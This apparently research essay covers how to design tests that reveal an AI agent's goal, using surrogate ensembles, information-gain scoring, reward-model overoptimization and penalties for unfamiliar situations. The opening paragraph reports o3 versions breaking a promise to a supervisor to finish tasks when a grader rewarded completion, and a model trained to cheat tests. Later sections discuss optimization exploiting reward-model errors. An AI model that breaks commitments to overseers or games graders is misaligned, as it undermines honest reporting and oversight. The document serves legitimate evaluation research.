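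The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could finish only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when these preferences were swapped. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers also found a difference in a model that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in the grader's favor on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

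The intervention can fail if a model does not recall the invented documents during a task, and recall was low in some of the environments. It can also fail if the model's idea of a grader differs from the one in the documents. But the researchers chose their three coding styles in advance, because the styles are neutral, common and easy to count. They did not search for the largest predicted gap, so their choice did not favor the styles on which the predictions were most wrong.

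## How much do several surrogates per goal help?

A tester with a single surrogate can't tell how much its prediction depends on how it happened to be trained. An ensemble of surrogates for the same goal hypothesis, each trained with a different random seed, data or method, gives some indication. If three surrogates for "go right" take one path at a fork and two take the other, the tester has a reason not to rely on any one of them.

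To use ensembles, a tester trains M surrogates for each of K goals. Write p_gm(y|x) for the prediction of surrogate m for goal g. The tester averages the predictions within each goal,

p̄_g(y|x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_gm(y|x)

and calculates the expected information gain from these K averages. Disagreement between goals moves the averages apart and raises the score. Disagreement within a goal makes that goal's average less certain, which usually lowers the score.

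### Information about the goal and about the surrogate

It matters that the averaging happens within each goal. A tester could instead pool all K × M surrogates into one committee and look for tests on which its members disagree. The chain rule of information theory shows what that search would find. If one surrogate for the agent's actual goal describes the agent correctly, and each of the M is equally likely to be the one, then

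I(g, m; y) = I(g; y) + I(m; y | g)

where I is the information that the result y is expected to provide. The left side is information about the goal and the surrogate together. On the right are the information about the goal and the information about which surrogate is correct, given the goal. Written as entropies, the two terms on the right are

I(g; y) = H[p̄(y|x)] − Σ_g p(g) H[p̄_g(y|x)]

I(m; y | g) = Σ_g p(g) { H[p̄_g(y|x)] − (1/M) Σ_m H[p_gm(y|x)] }

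where p̄ is the average over all goals. When the two are added, the entropies of the goal averages cancel. What remains is the pooled committee's score, so the committee seeks both kinds of information.

*Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments* (2019) uses this sum, which statisticians call the total entropy criterion, to find out both which model describes how predators feed and what the model's parameters are. But a goal tester mainly wants the first term.

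Suppose a tester trains five surrogates per goal and applies them to the fork where the agent would go left 90% of the time with either goal. All five A surrogates predict left with probability 0.95. Three of the B surrogates predict 0.05 and the other two correctly predict 0.90, so the average for B is 0.39. On a second test, every A surrogate predicts left with probability 0.90 and every B surrogate predicts 0.20.

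| Score, in bits | Fork | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| One surrogate per goal (0.95 and 0.05 at the fork) | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Pooled committee of ten | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Information about the goal | 0.29 | 0.40 |

At the fork, 0.30 of the committee's 0.59 bits are about which B surrogate is correct. The committee would therefore choose the fork, and so would a tester with one surrogate per goal if the one for B were among the three bad ones. Averaging within each goal removes those 0.30 bits and lowers the fork's score to 0.29. That is still too high, since the fork's true value is zero, but it is below the second test's score, so the tester would choose the second test.

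Machine learning researchers call the pooled score BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, and use it to choose which data to label. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, criticize it for seeking information that is irrelevant to the task. In their example, a model has to make predictions only between 0 and 1 on a line, but it can take measurements anywhere on the line. As the measurements move farther from that interval and from each other, they provide unlimited information about the model as a whole and, in the limit, none about the interval. In one experiment, models trained on data chosen by BALD became less accurate as the pool of candidates grew, because a larger pool contained more obscure inputs for BALD to select. The researchers' alternative score counts only information about the predictions that matter. Averaging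 within goals applies the same principle by counting only information about the goal.

Learning about the surrogate can still help the tester identify the agent's goal. If the tester could first find out which kind of B surrogate describes the agent, perhaps from its habits on ordinary levels, the fork would give 0.71 bits in three cases out of five and almost nothing in the other two. By the surrogates' predictions, the average would be 0.43 bits instead of 0.29. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2023) argues more generally that when unknowns of no interest in themselves can distort the inference, a learner has to identify their distribution too, and could alternate between the two aims. The analysis assumes that the learner knows the correct likelihoods, which a goal tester does not.

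### How far averaging reduces the error

Averaging M predictions reduces the part of surrogate error that varies from one surrogate to another. If each error has variance s² and any two have correlation r, the variance of their mean is

s² (1/M + (M − 1)r/M)

This follows from adding up M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of rs², then dividing by M². Dividing s² by the result gives the effective ensemble size, the number of independent surrogates that would do equally well:

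M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

When r = 0, the effective size is M. When r is positive, it cannot exceed 1/r, so any number of surrogates whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to at most two independent ones. Three surrogates with a correlation of 0.1 have an effective size of 2.5, more than any number with a correlation of 0.5 can reach.

The earlier example had 100 worthless tests and one familiar test with a true disagreement of 1.0. The net error on a worthless test had a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the tester trains M pairs of surrogates, with one surrogate for each goal in every pair, and scores each test by the difference between the two goals' average predictions. The formula applies with s = 1 and r as the correlation between the net errors of different pairs. The table shows the average highest score among the 100 worthless tests.

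| Surrogates per goal | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.74 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 1.45 | 1.82 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 1.27 | 1.71 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1.09 | 1.61 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.87 | 1.50 |

With eight surrogates per goal and independent errors, the highest score among the worthless tests averages below the familiar test's score of 1.0. But that highest score varies, so the search would still pick a worthless test 37% of the time. Sixteen surrogates per goal reduce this to 0.6%. If the surrogates' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the search would pick a worthless test more than 99% of the time, however many surrogates the tester trained.

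None of the studies discussed here reports r for goal surrogates, but correlations are high among language models that act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labeled about 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula then gives an effective size of 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On those items, 51% of the wrong answers were "contradiction".

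The formula describes typical errors, but a search selects for extreme ones. If all surrogates for a goal fail together on one strange kind of level and err independently elsewhere, the average correlation between their errors may be low, but the search can still find that kind of level.

### Why agreement can't rule out shared error

Shared error is the part that all members of an ensemble have in common, and no comparison among the members can reveal it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for panels of models that score a language model's responses. Their argument carries over directly to surrogates. Suppose that on test x an agent with goal B would end up at position b, and that surrogate m predicts b + e_m. For any number h,

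b + e_m = (b + h) + (e_m − h)

The same predictions therefore fit a world where the agent would end up at b + h and every surrogate's error is lower by h. We can't tell these worlds apart from the predictions alone, including the differences between surrogates, however many surrogates there are. Assuming that the errors average zero over all candidates doesn't help, because the proof lets h vary between candidates as long as it averages zero. We would need outside evidence or a further assumption about the errors.

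Disagreement can even give the wrong impression of the risk. Afrin and Shihab define it as the members' average squared distance from their mean. When each error has variance s², the expected disagreement and the variance of the mean's error add up to s², so the expected disagreement falls as the variance of the mean's error rises. The figures below are for five surrogates with s = 1.

| Correlation between errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
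|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The ensemble whose members agree most closely is the least accurate one here. This holds only when the individual errors are equally large. If the errors on two tests differ in size but are equally correlated, greater disagreement between members indicates greater error.

Averaging several surrogates removes much of their independent error, so when a search picks a test that scores high by mistake, the surrogates for a goal tend to be wrong together. If errors are normal and have a correlation of 0.3 between surrogates for the same goal, shared error accounts on average for 30% of the error in a worthless test's winning score with one surrogate per goal, and 77% with eight. Agreement within each goal is therefore weaker evidence about a test that the search selected than about one picked at random.

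Afrin and Shihab also bound the expected loss in quality when a panel picks the highest-scoring of N candidates instead of the best one. If the errors have light tails, the loss is at most 2√(2v ln N), where v measures the spread of the panel's average error. They simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, and the average loss never exceeded the bound. The simulated errors were normal, which satisfies the light-tail assumption, so this mainly confirms the calculations.

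Their tests with real models are more informative. They formed all 31 possible panels from five reward models, and for each grade-school math problem, each panel chose among up to 32 answers that a small language model had written. The panel of five overstated the chosen answer's score by 0.107 less than single reward models did, on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1. It also chose a correct answer more often, but only by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Choosing by the panel's average score gave a correct answer on 10% of the 120 test problems, although 37% of them had a correct answer available. None of five other ways of combining or selecting the scores chose reliably better answers than the plain average.

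In a separate experiment, four reward models from three families had an effective size of about 1.5. This figure may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another reward model, and they prove that any independent error in such a reference looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. Two references with independent errors would solve this problem, but two they tried had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor guide to quality. A goal tester has no such reference for goals the agent doesn't have.

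### What ensembles have done for reward models

Most evidence on ensembles in searches of this kind comes from reward models, which are usually pretrained language models that developers fine-tune to score responses. Optimizing a language model's responses for high reward selects for the reward model's errors, much as searching for disagreement selects for surrogates' errors.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles to judge summaries and used the members' disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label. Choosing 4,096 comparisons this way led to no better accuracy than choosing them at random. To find out why, they created a dataset with known correct probabilities and compared each prediction's error with the members' disagreement about it. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, which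 explains about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect that the members were too similar because all came from a single pretrained model. In an earlier project with simulated robots and Atari games, a similar method had helped in about three-quarters of tasks.

Afrin and Shihab tried the idea again in a small pilot by training a language model on prompts that their reward models disagreed about. This model scored slightly higher than one trained on random prompts in all three runs, but the average advantage of 0.023 had a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the result is inconclusive.

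Ensembles did better as a defense against optimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model as the true standard and trained on its judgments five smaller ones that differed only in their random seed. They generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing with an ensemble instead of a single reward model improved the true score by about 30%, or by about 75% when they had reversed a quarter of the training labels.

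With the faulty labels, choosing by the plain average still made the true score fall eventually as the number of responses grew. Two more cautious rules prevented this: using the lowest score that any member gave, and subtracting a penalty for variance among the members from the average. When the researchers trained a language model on the reward instead of selecting from its responses, these rules also needed a small KL penalty. Going from three members to four helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little, as one would expect if the members' errors are correlated.

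A goal tester could copy the lowest-score rule by scoring each test by the smallest disagreement between any A surrogate and any B surrogate. The fork would then score 0.007 bits, because two B surrogates predict almost the same as the A surrogates, and the second test would still score 0.40. But one broken surrogate can give a good test a low score under this rule. If one of the five B surrogates wrongly predicted 0.90 on the second test, the smallest disagreement would be zero, while averaging predictions within each goal would still give 0.26 bits.

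*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for averaging surrogates. When a model is optimized for a learned reward instead of the true one, the paper bounds the resulting difference in true reward by the distance between the two rewards on the original model's responses. Averaging surrogates reduces that distance only to the extent that their errors cancel.

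The artificial standard in Coste and colleagues' experiment may have made the problem easier. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models. These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points.

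Differences appeared when one reward model selected the best of several summaries and the others scored its choice. The table gives average scores for the largest of the three model sizes.

| Number of summaries to choose from | Score from the selecting model | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
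| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Here, the optimizer's curse grows with the size of the search. With 64 summaries, the selecting model's score was 0.53 higher than that of models with different pretraining. Comparing it with models that shared its pretraining revealed less than half of this gap, because those models made many of the same errors. Even the values in the last column may be too high, since all the reward models were trained on the same preference data.

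Varying the pretraining therefore made a better ensemble. The researchers used reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries, then checked how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one. It did so 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90.0% with five that also differed in pretraining.

But some failures survived in every ensemble. After training on the reward for helpfulness, about half of a model's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long when the reward was for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the ensemble members had learned to reward these features, so their scores agreed. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can show uncertainty near the boundary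 between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The levels that distinguish goals are often just as far from the surrogates' training data.

Later work shows that members from different developers can also share exploitable errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve math problems, using the average judgment of the model itself and three models from other companies as the reward. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

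### Costs and cheaper versions

Training M surrogates for each of K goals takes K × M training runs, and the search has to run every surrogate on every candidate test. At the 40 hours of GPU time that Ramanauskas and Şimşek reported for one agent, training eight surrogates for each of four goals would take 1,280 hours, compared with 160 for one per goal. To get the most useful variety among surrogates, Eisenstein and colleagues had to repeat the pretraining, which normally takes much more computation than fine-tuning.

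Several methods reduce computation by reusing most of one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a reward model with one shared body and three small output layers, which performed about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other methods. One gives each member a small set of additional weights, which worked better than separate output layers in an earlier comparison. Another averages the weights of several trained models into one, which makes the search faster but leaves no separate predictions to compare.

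These results don't show that low-compute ensembles have varied errors. Three separate reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model may share most of their errors, so an ensemble could match them without having varied errors itself. A shared body is a particular risk for surrogates, because if it encodes an unusual background as a wall, every output layer receives the same wrong information and the surrogates will agree. Given a fixed budget, a tester would usually do better with a few surrogates that differ in network type, training levels and training method than with many that differ only in their last layer.

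The tester can vary each goal's surrogates while keeping the two goals' surrogates comparable by training them in pairs, one for each goal. Both surrogates in a pair use the same network, levels and seed, and all three change from one pair to the next. Averaging over the pairs then reduces the errors that don't cancel within each pair.

### When surrogates for one goal differ for good reason

Surrogates for the same goal may also disagree even when none of them is badly trained, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 100 agents did when only their random seeds differed. The agent under test could resemble any of the surrogates. Differences within an ensemble therefore reflect both surrogate error and real variety among policies that serve the same goal, and the two can't be separated using the ensemble alone.

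Averaging within each goal correctly handles real variety among agents if the ensemble is large and representative. Suppose that at some forks the seed determines which way an agent goes. For either goal, 40% of agents go left with probability 0.95 and the other 60% with probability 0.05. With many surrogates, both goals' averages approach 0.41 and the score approaches zero. This is correct because an agent's choice at such a fork gives no information about its goal.

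Small ensembles can make such a fork look informative by chance. With one surrogate per goal, the two make opposite predictions at 48% of these forks, each of which then scores 0.71 bits. With five per goal, all the surrogates for one goal predict left and all those for the other predict right at about one fork in 630, assuming that the forks are independent. A search through thousands of forks would find several of these. With ten per goal, it happens at about one fork in 790,000. Doubling the ensemble roughly squares the number of forks that a tester can search before expecting such a coincidence, so variety that is independent from fork to fork is manageable.

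Adding a penalty for disagreement among surrogates for the same goal, like the variance penalty Coste and colleagues used for rewards, can discard good tests. Suppose every A surrogate goes left with probability 0.90, while half the B surrogates go left with probability 0.05 and half with probability 0.45. The B surrogates differ widely from each other, but they all differ from the A surrogates, and the test is worth 0.34 bits. Averaging the predictions for each goal already accounts for the differences among its surrogates, so the penalty would count them twice.

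The average can also be wrong because the ensemble doesn't represent the agents that training could produce. *Knowing what to know* (Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell, 2023) studies a similar problem in psychology, where an experimenter chooses questions to find out which of several models describes a person. Each model has parameters that vary between people, so its prediction is an average over assumed parameter values, just as a goal's prediction is an average over surrogates. When the assumed values didn't match the population, the inference could favor the wrong model, and choosing the most informative questions made this worse. When the model was known and only its parameters were uncertain, choosing questions this way still worked better than using a fixed set. The experimenter's assumptions about the population affect a model's average prediction but not the predictions of any particular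 parameter value.

A tester makes the same mistake by training every surrogate with one method when the agent under test was trained with another. Discarding surrogates because they behave differently from the rest can make the problem worse, since the agent may resemble the discarded ones.

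## What does penalizing unfamiliar situations gain and lose?

Even surrogates from different training methods can share errors, and these errors tend to be largest in situations unlike the surrogates' training. A tester can therefore lower each test's score according to how unfamiliar it is:

penalized score(x) = D(x) − λ U(x)

Here D(x) is the predicted disagreement on test x, U(x) measures how unfamiliar x is, and λ is a weight of zero or more that the tester chooses. The weight sets how much extra predicted disagreement makes up for a test being less familiar. If D is in bits and λ is 0.1, a test that is one unit less familiar than another needs 0.1 bits more predicted disagreement to score the same.

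In the earlier example, the choice was between one familiar test with a true disagreement of 1.0 and 100 worthless unfamiliar tests. Subtracting 3 from every unfamiliar test's score raises the chance of picking the familiar test from almost zero to 99%. The penalty loses nothing in that example because none of the unfamiliar tests are good, but in goal testing the good tests are often unfamiliar.

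### Measures of unfamiliarity

One measure of unfamiliarity uses a generative model to learn the probability distribution p(x) of the training situations, and sets the penalty to −log p(x). *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) was an early study of how such models treat inputs from outside their training data. The later *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods, and a score that corrects for complexity detects unfamiliar images much better.

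*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers the explanation that the most probable inputs need not be typical. Suppose a level generator puts an obstacle on each of 100 squares with probability 0.1. The most probable level has no obstacles, and it is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular level with ten. But an empty level appears only once in about 38,000 levels, because there are so many ways to place ten obstacles. Penalizing low likelihood would push the search toward nearly empty levels, which hardly appear in the surrogates' training data. The paper's test instead checks whether an input's likelihood is in the usual range for training data, so a likelihood that is too high also counts as a warning.

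A generative model that fits the data better doesn't necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) modeled image features with one bell-shaped cluster per category. As they gradually made the model's fit worse, the model got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images.

Distance to the training data is another measure, but it depends on how the tester represents a situation. Moving the coin changes few pixels, while a new background changes almost all of them. A common alternative is distance between a network's internal features, but training doesn't push a network to learn features that its task doesn't require. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used feature distance to detect pictures of dogs. It scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect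 detection scores 1. In other experiments, keeping only the most useful features improved detection by more than 0.10 on average, but the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image were worse for other kinds.

A tester can also train a classifier to tell candidate tests from training situations. If the classifier sees equal numbers of each and gives the probability c(x) that x is a candidate, Bayes' rule implies

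c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = p_candidate(x) / p_training(x)

The logarithm of this density ratio can serve as U(x). Unlike a probability density, the ratio doesn't depend on the units or coordinates used to describe a situation. But the classifier learns only from the unfamiliar situations the tester gives it. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more closely related to the known classes. A search that generates new levels could soon move beyond the classifier's examples, so the tester would have to keep retraining it.

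Finally, the tester can set a hard limit on the candidates, such as allowing only ordinary levels in which the coin has moved. This requires no weight, and no predicted disagreement, however large, can override it. But the tester has to decide in advance which changes are safe. The limit excludes any good test outside it, and it still allows strange combinations of ordinary parts.

With any of the graded measures, the search also selects for errors in the penalty. If U(x) is too low by u, the penalized score is too high by λu. Raising the weight λ therefore shifts selection from surrogate errors toward penalty errors. Applying the penalty only to a level generator's average output is even riskier when errors are heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues' result on KL penalties implies. Disagreement among surrogates for the same goal can be an additional warning, but Li and colleagues point out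 that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as a model gets more ordinary training data, even though unfamiliar situations remain just as unfamiliar.

### A search for informative hypothetical behavior

The closest worked example of a penalized search comes from Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their program, ReQueST, learns what a user wants by asking the user to label behavior. It doesn't wait for informative behavior to occur, but invents sequences of states and actions, called trajectories, by choosing the trajectory τ that maximizes

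J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood under a generative model, and J(τ) estimates how useful a label would be. This is the penalized score with J replacing predicted disagreement and −log p measuring unfamiliarity.

ReQueST uses four versions of J. The first measures disagreement among four neural networks that classify each step as good, unsafe or neutral, using the average KL divergence between each network's prediction and the mean prediction. The second favors the highest predicted reward, to find behavior that the networks wrongly rate as good. The third favors the lowest predicted reward, to find unsafe behavior, and the fourth favors the greatest distance from trajectories that already have labels. ReQueST generates a query with each version, adds the user's labels to its data and retrains the networks.

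Reddy and colleagues compared different weights for this penalty on three tasks with simulated users. With an infinite weight, the search could choose only the actions, and a learned model of the environment determined what happened next.

| Task | Change between training and final test | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | From the digits 5–9 to the digits 0–4 | Intermediate |
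| Navigating around a trap to a goal | Start in the opposite corner, closer to the trap | Zero |
| Driving a simulated racing car | None | Infinite |

Penalizing unfamiliar situations helped most when the final test resembled training, and did harm when it didn't. The navigation result is weak evidence for this, because the researchers tried only penalty weights of zero and infinity, and designed the task as a check where zero should do better. In the racing task, large finite weights still produced incomprehensible trajectories, so the researchers changed how the program represented trajectories and started each one from a real state.

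The digit result also depends on the generative model's training data. Reddy and colleagues trained the model on all ten digits, although the training environment contained only 5 to 9. The penalty therefore discouraged images that didn't look like digits, but not the digits missing from the training environment. A generative model trained only on 5 to 9 would probably have penalized the queries the program most needed.

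The invented queries helped when conditions changed. In the navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that had learned only from behavior in the training environment failed 75% of the time. Under training conditions, ReQueST did about as well as the simpler methods or worse on the digit and navigation tasks.

The four versions of J had different strengths. Dropping queries about disagreement hurt performance on digits and navigation, while dropping queries about low reward hurt most in racing, where unsafe states were otherwise rare. Queries far from the existing data helped with digits at first but later slowed learning. The program measured them as distant, but they looked like digits it already had.

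These results don't establish which weight a goal tester should use. In ReQueST, the user supplies the correct label, so a trajectory on which the networks mistakenly disagree still helps correct them. A goal tester gets no such label, so mistaken disagreement does more harm, which is a reason for a larger penalty. The simulated users could also label any trajectory, while real people might not understand a strange one.

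*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of ReQueST with real people, on the task of collecting apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. The search chose only actions, and a learned simulator generated the resulting video, so the candidates were in effect under a hard limit. The search selected for high or low predicted reward rather than disagreement. The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average, and the whole procedure involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training than standard reinforcement learning.

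Most of the human effort went into making the simulator reliable. People spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator and only 10 hours giving feedback on behavior. The researchers told them to explore as well as collect apples, so that the simulator would cover more situations. When unfamiliar situations are penalized, the range of available tests depends on how widely someone has already explored.

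### The tests that a strong penalty removes

Goals that fit the training behavior equally well differ mainly outside the training situations, so a strong penalty on unfamiliar situations removes the tests that could tell them apart.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem. A consequentialist wants as few deaths as possible, while a deontologist refuses to divert a train toward anyone. Suppose that in every training situation, either one track is empty or the train's current track has fewer people than the other. The two always make the same choice in training, because they differ only when the current track has more people and the other track isn't empty.

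CoinRun is an even clearer case, because a perfect generative model of its training levels would give zero probability to any level with the coin moved. The penalty −log p would then be infinite, so any positive weight λ would exclude every such level. Suppose an imperfect model instead makes a level with the coin behind the agent a million times less probable than an ordinary level, which adds about 20 bits to the penalty. That level has a predicted information gain of 0.53 bits, compared with zero for an ordinary level, so the search would choose it only if λ were below about 0.027.

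The tester can reduce this conflict by penalizing a level only for how unusual the rest of it is, given the coin's position. The penalty would then apply to a strange background but not to a moved coin in ordinary surroundings. This works only if the tester knows which features separate the goals. Here the coin is part of the goal hypotheses, but if a goal depended on a color or texture nobody had thought of, the penalty would still apply to unusual values of that feature.

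In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) study preferences that appear only in new environments. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape in small mazes. An agent that always finds a red cross could be looking for red objects or for crosses, and its behavior in training doesn't show which.

The researchers then put two objects in each maze. They tried all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colors and shapes that no agent had been trained to reach, and ran each agent 100 times per pair. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. The one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Across agents, shape tended to matter more than color.

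Two-object mazes were a new kind of situation for the agents trained with a single object in the maze, but their choices were still consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three-quarters of the object pairs. For the remaining pairs, excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted 89.73% of the time which object the agent would reach more often.

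Agents also kept some preference for features of the first object after a second stage of training with a new one, and reversing the order of two objects that shared a feature could significantly change the final preferences. A goal tester who refused to use two-object mazes could not have discovered any of this. The agents' consistent choices show that behavior in unfamiliar situations can be orderly enough to measure, though they don't prove that an agent has a goal in any deeper sense. The evidence comes from one type of network in one type of maze, with one random seed for each training history.

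### Unfamiliar to the surrogate, to the agent or in use

The two-object mazes put new objects in an ordinary maze layout, so the agents could still use their training to navigate. A test can be unfamiliar in several ways, and a single penalty for unfamiliarity treats them all alike.

If a test is unfamiliar to the surrogates, the tester can keep it and train the surrogates on more kinds of situations. For example, the tester can train a "get the coin" surrogate with coins in every part of the level. Another way to improve predictions is to learn from how other agents behave in unfamiliar situations, as Brown and Young did. They fitted a model with 57 shared parameters that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. On training histories the model hadn't seen, the average KL divergence between actual and predicted choices was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for giving every outcome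 the same probability.

Training the surrogates more can introduce a different error. A surrogate that has practiced with coins behind the starting point will turn around and walk left. An agent that pursues the coin but has only ever found it on the right may never have learned to turn around. In that case, the surrogate is too capable and predicts a difference that the agent under test wouldn't show.

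When a test is unfamiliar to an agent, the result may reflect a lack of ability rather than the agent's goal. An agent that can't get past a new obstacle gets stuck whatever its goal, so the true disagreement between goals is small. Penalizing unfamiliarity is useful here even if the surrogates have practiced on the obstacle, but the penalty should apply to the skills the test requires, not to the choice it offers. Brown and Young also recorded how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps. If they had recorded only which object each agent reached first, an agent that usually got lost could have appeared to have a strong preference because of a few lucky runs. But an agent may also reach neither object because it wants neither, so the record doesn't completely separate ability from preference.

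A test may also be unlike deployment, the conditions in which people will use the agent. Even if the surrogates are right and the agent is capable, the test result is then less relevant, because an agent's behavior on a bizarre level may not predict its behavior in use. In ReQueST, the best penalty weight depended largely on how much the final test differed from training. A goal tester who expects coins to appear anywhere in deployment has no reason to penalize a moved coin as unlike deployment, even if the agent has never seen one.

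### Choosing representative data

Tang and colleagues measure familiarity against the situations in which a model will have to make predictions. Their approach starts from the three-part division of prediction error described earlier. Let f* be the true relationship, f̄ the best approximation that the model can represent, and f̂ the program's current prediction. Then

E[(f̂ − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

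where E is the average over the situations that matter. The formula follows from writing f̂ − f* as the sum of f̂ − f̄ and f̄ − f*, then squaring. No choice of data can reduce the error of f̄. Better data can bring f̂ closer to f̄, or make the two errors offset each other. The researchers also derive an upper bound on the total error that is proportional to the largest ratio between how often a situation occurs in use and how often it occurs in the training data. If the data neglect some common situation, that ratio is large.

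They turn this into a score that rewards informative and representative data:

R-I(x) = EIG(x) × [1 − λ MMD(h + x) / MMD(h)]

Here h is the set of inputs chosen so far, h + x is the set after adding x, and MMD is the distance between a set and the situations in use. When λ is 0.5, the information gain is multiplied by 0.55 if x reduces that distance by 10%, and by 0.45 if x increases it by 10%. When λ is 1, these factors become 0.10 and −0.10, so any input that makes the data less representative gets a negative score.

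The full method, R-IDeA, multiplies this score by a further factor meant to favor inputs where new data would make the errors offset each other. It trains another predictor, g, to fit the existing data while differing from f̂, and uses it as a substitute for the unknown f̄. The factor is

1 / (1 + exp(τ − |f̂(x) − g(x)|))

where τ is the size of gap the tester requires. The theorem offered in support of this step doesn't hold in general, because a large gap doesn't determine whether the two errors have the same sign. If f* is 1, f̄ is 0 and f̂ is 10, the gap is large but the errors have opposite signs. The case for this factor therefore rests on the experiments.

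Tang and colleagues ran three experiments with wrong models. They fitted a straight line to a quadratic curve using 10 inputs, located two sound sources from 30 measurements, and predicted the concentration of a drug in the blood from 10 samples. With suitable settings, R-IDeA predicted more accurately in all three than random choice, information gain alone or R-I. In the straight-line experiment, R-I also did better than random choice and information gain alone. When the researchers fitted a quadratic model instead, all the methods had similar errors.

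The wrong settings could remove the advantage. When the researchers fitted a line to a cubic curve with λ at 0.25, both R-I and R-IDeA did worse than random choice. In the drug experiment, R-IDeA did worse than random at a λ of 0.25 and better at 1, but in the sound experiment it did worse than random at 1. The researchers leave a rule for choosing λ and τ to future work.

For a goal tester, the reference situations matter as much as the weight. R-I will penalize moving the coin if they are ordinary CoinRun levels, but not if they are levels with coins in many places. The R-I experiments, like those of Sloman and colleagues, measured prediction accuracy, not how well a program picks the right hypothesis from a list.

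### Setting the weight

The best penalty weight depends on whether any unfamiliar tests are good, which the tester doesn't know. The table covers the earlier familiar test and the 100 worthless ones, with the same penalty on every unfamiliar test. The right-hand column adds one unfamiliar test with a true disagreement of 3.0. Each figure is the average true disagreement of the test the search picks. Surrogate errors on unfamiliar tests have a standard deviation of 1 throughout.

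| Penalty on unfamiliar tests | All unfamiliar tests worthless | One good unfamiliar test added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

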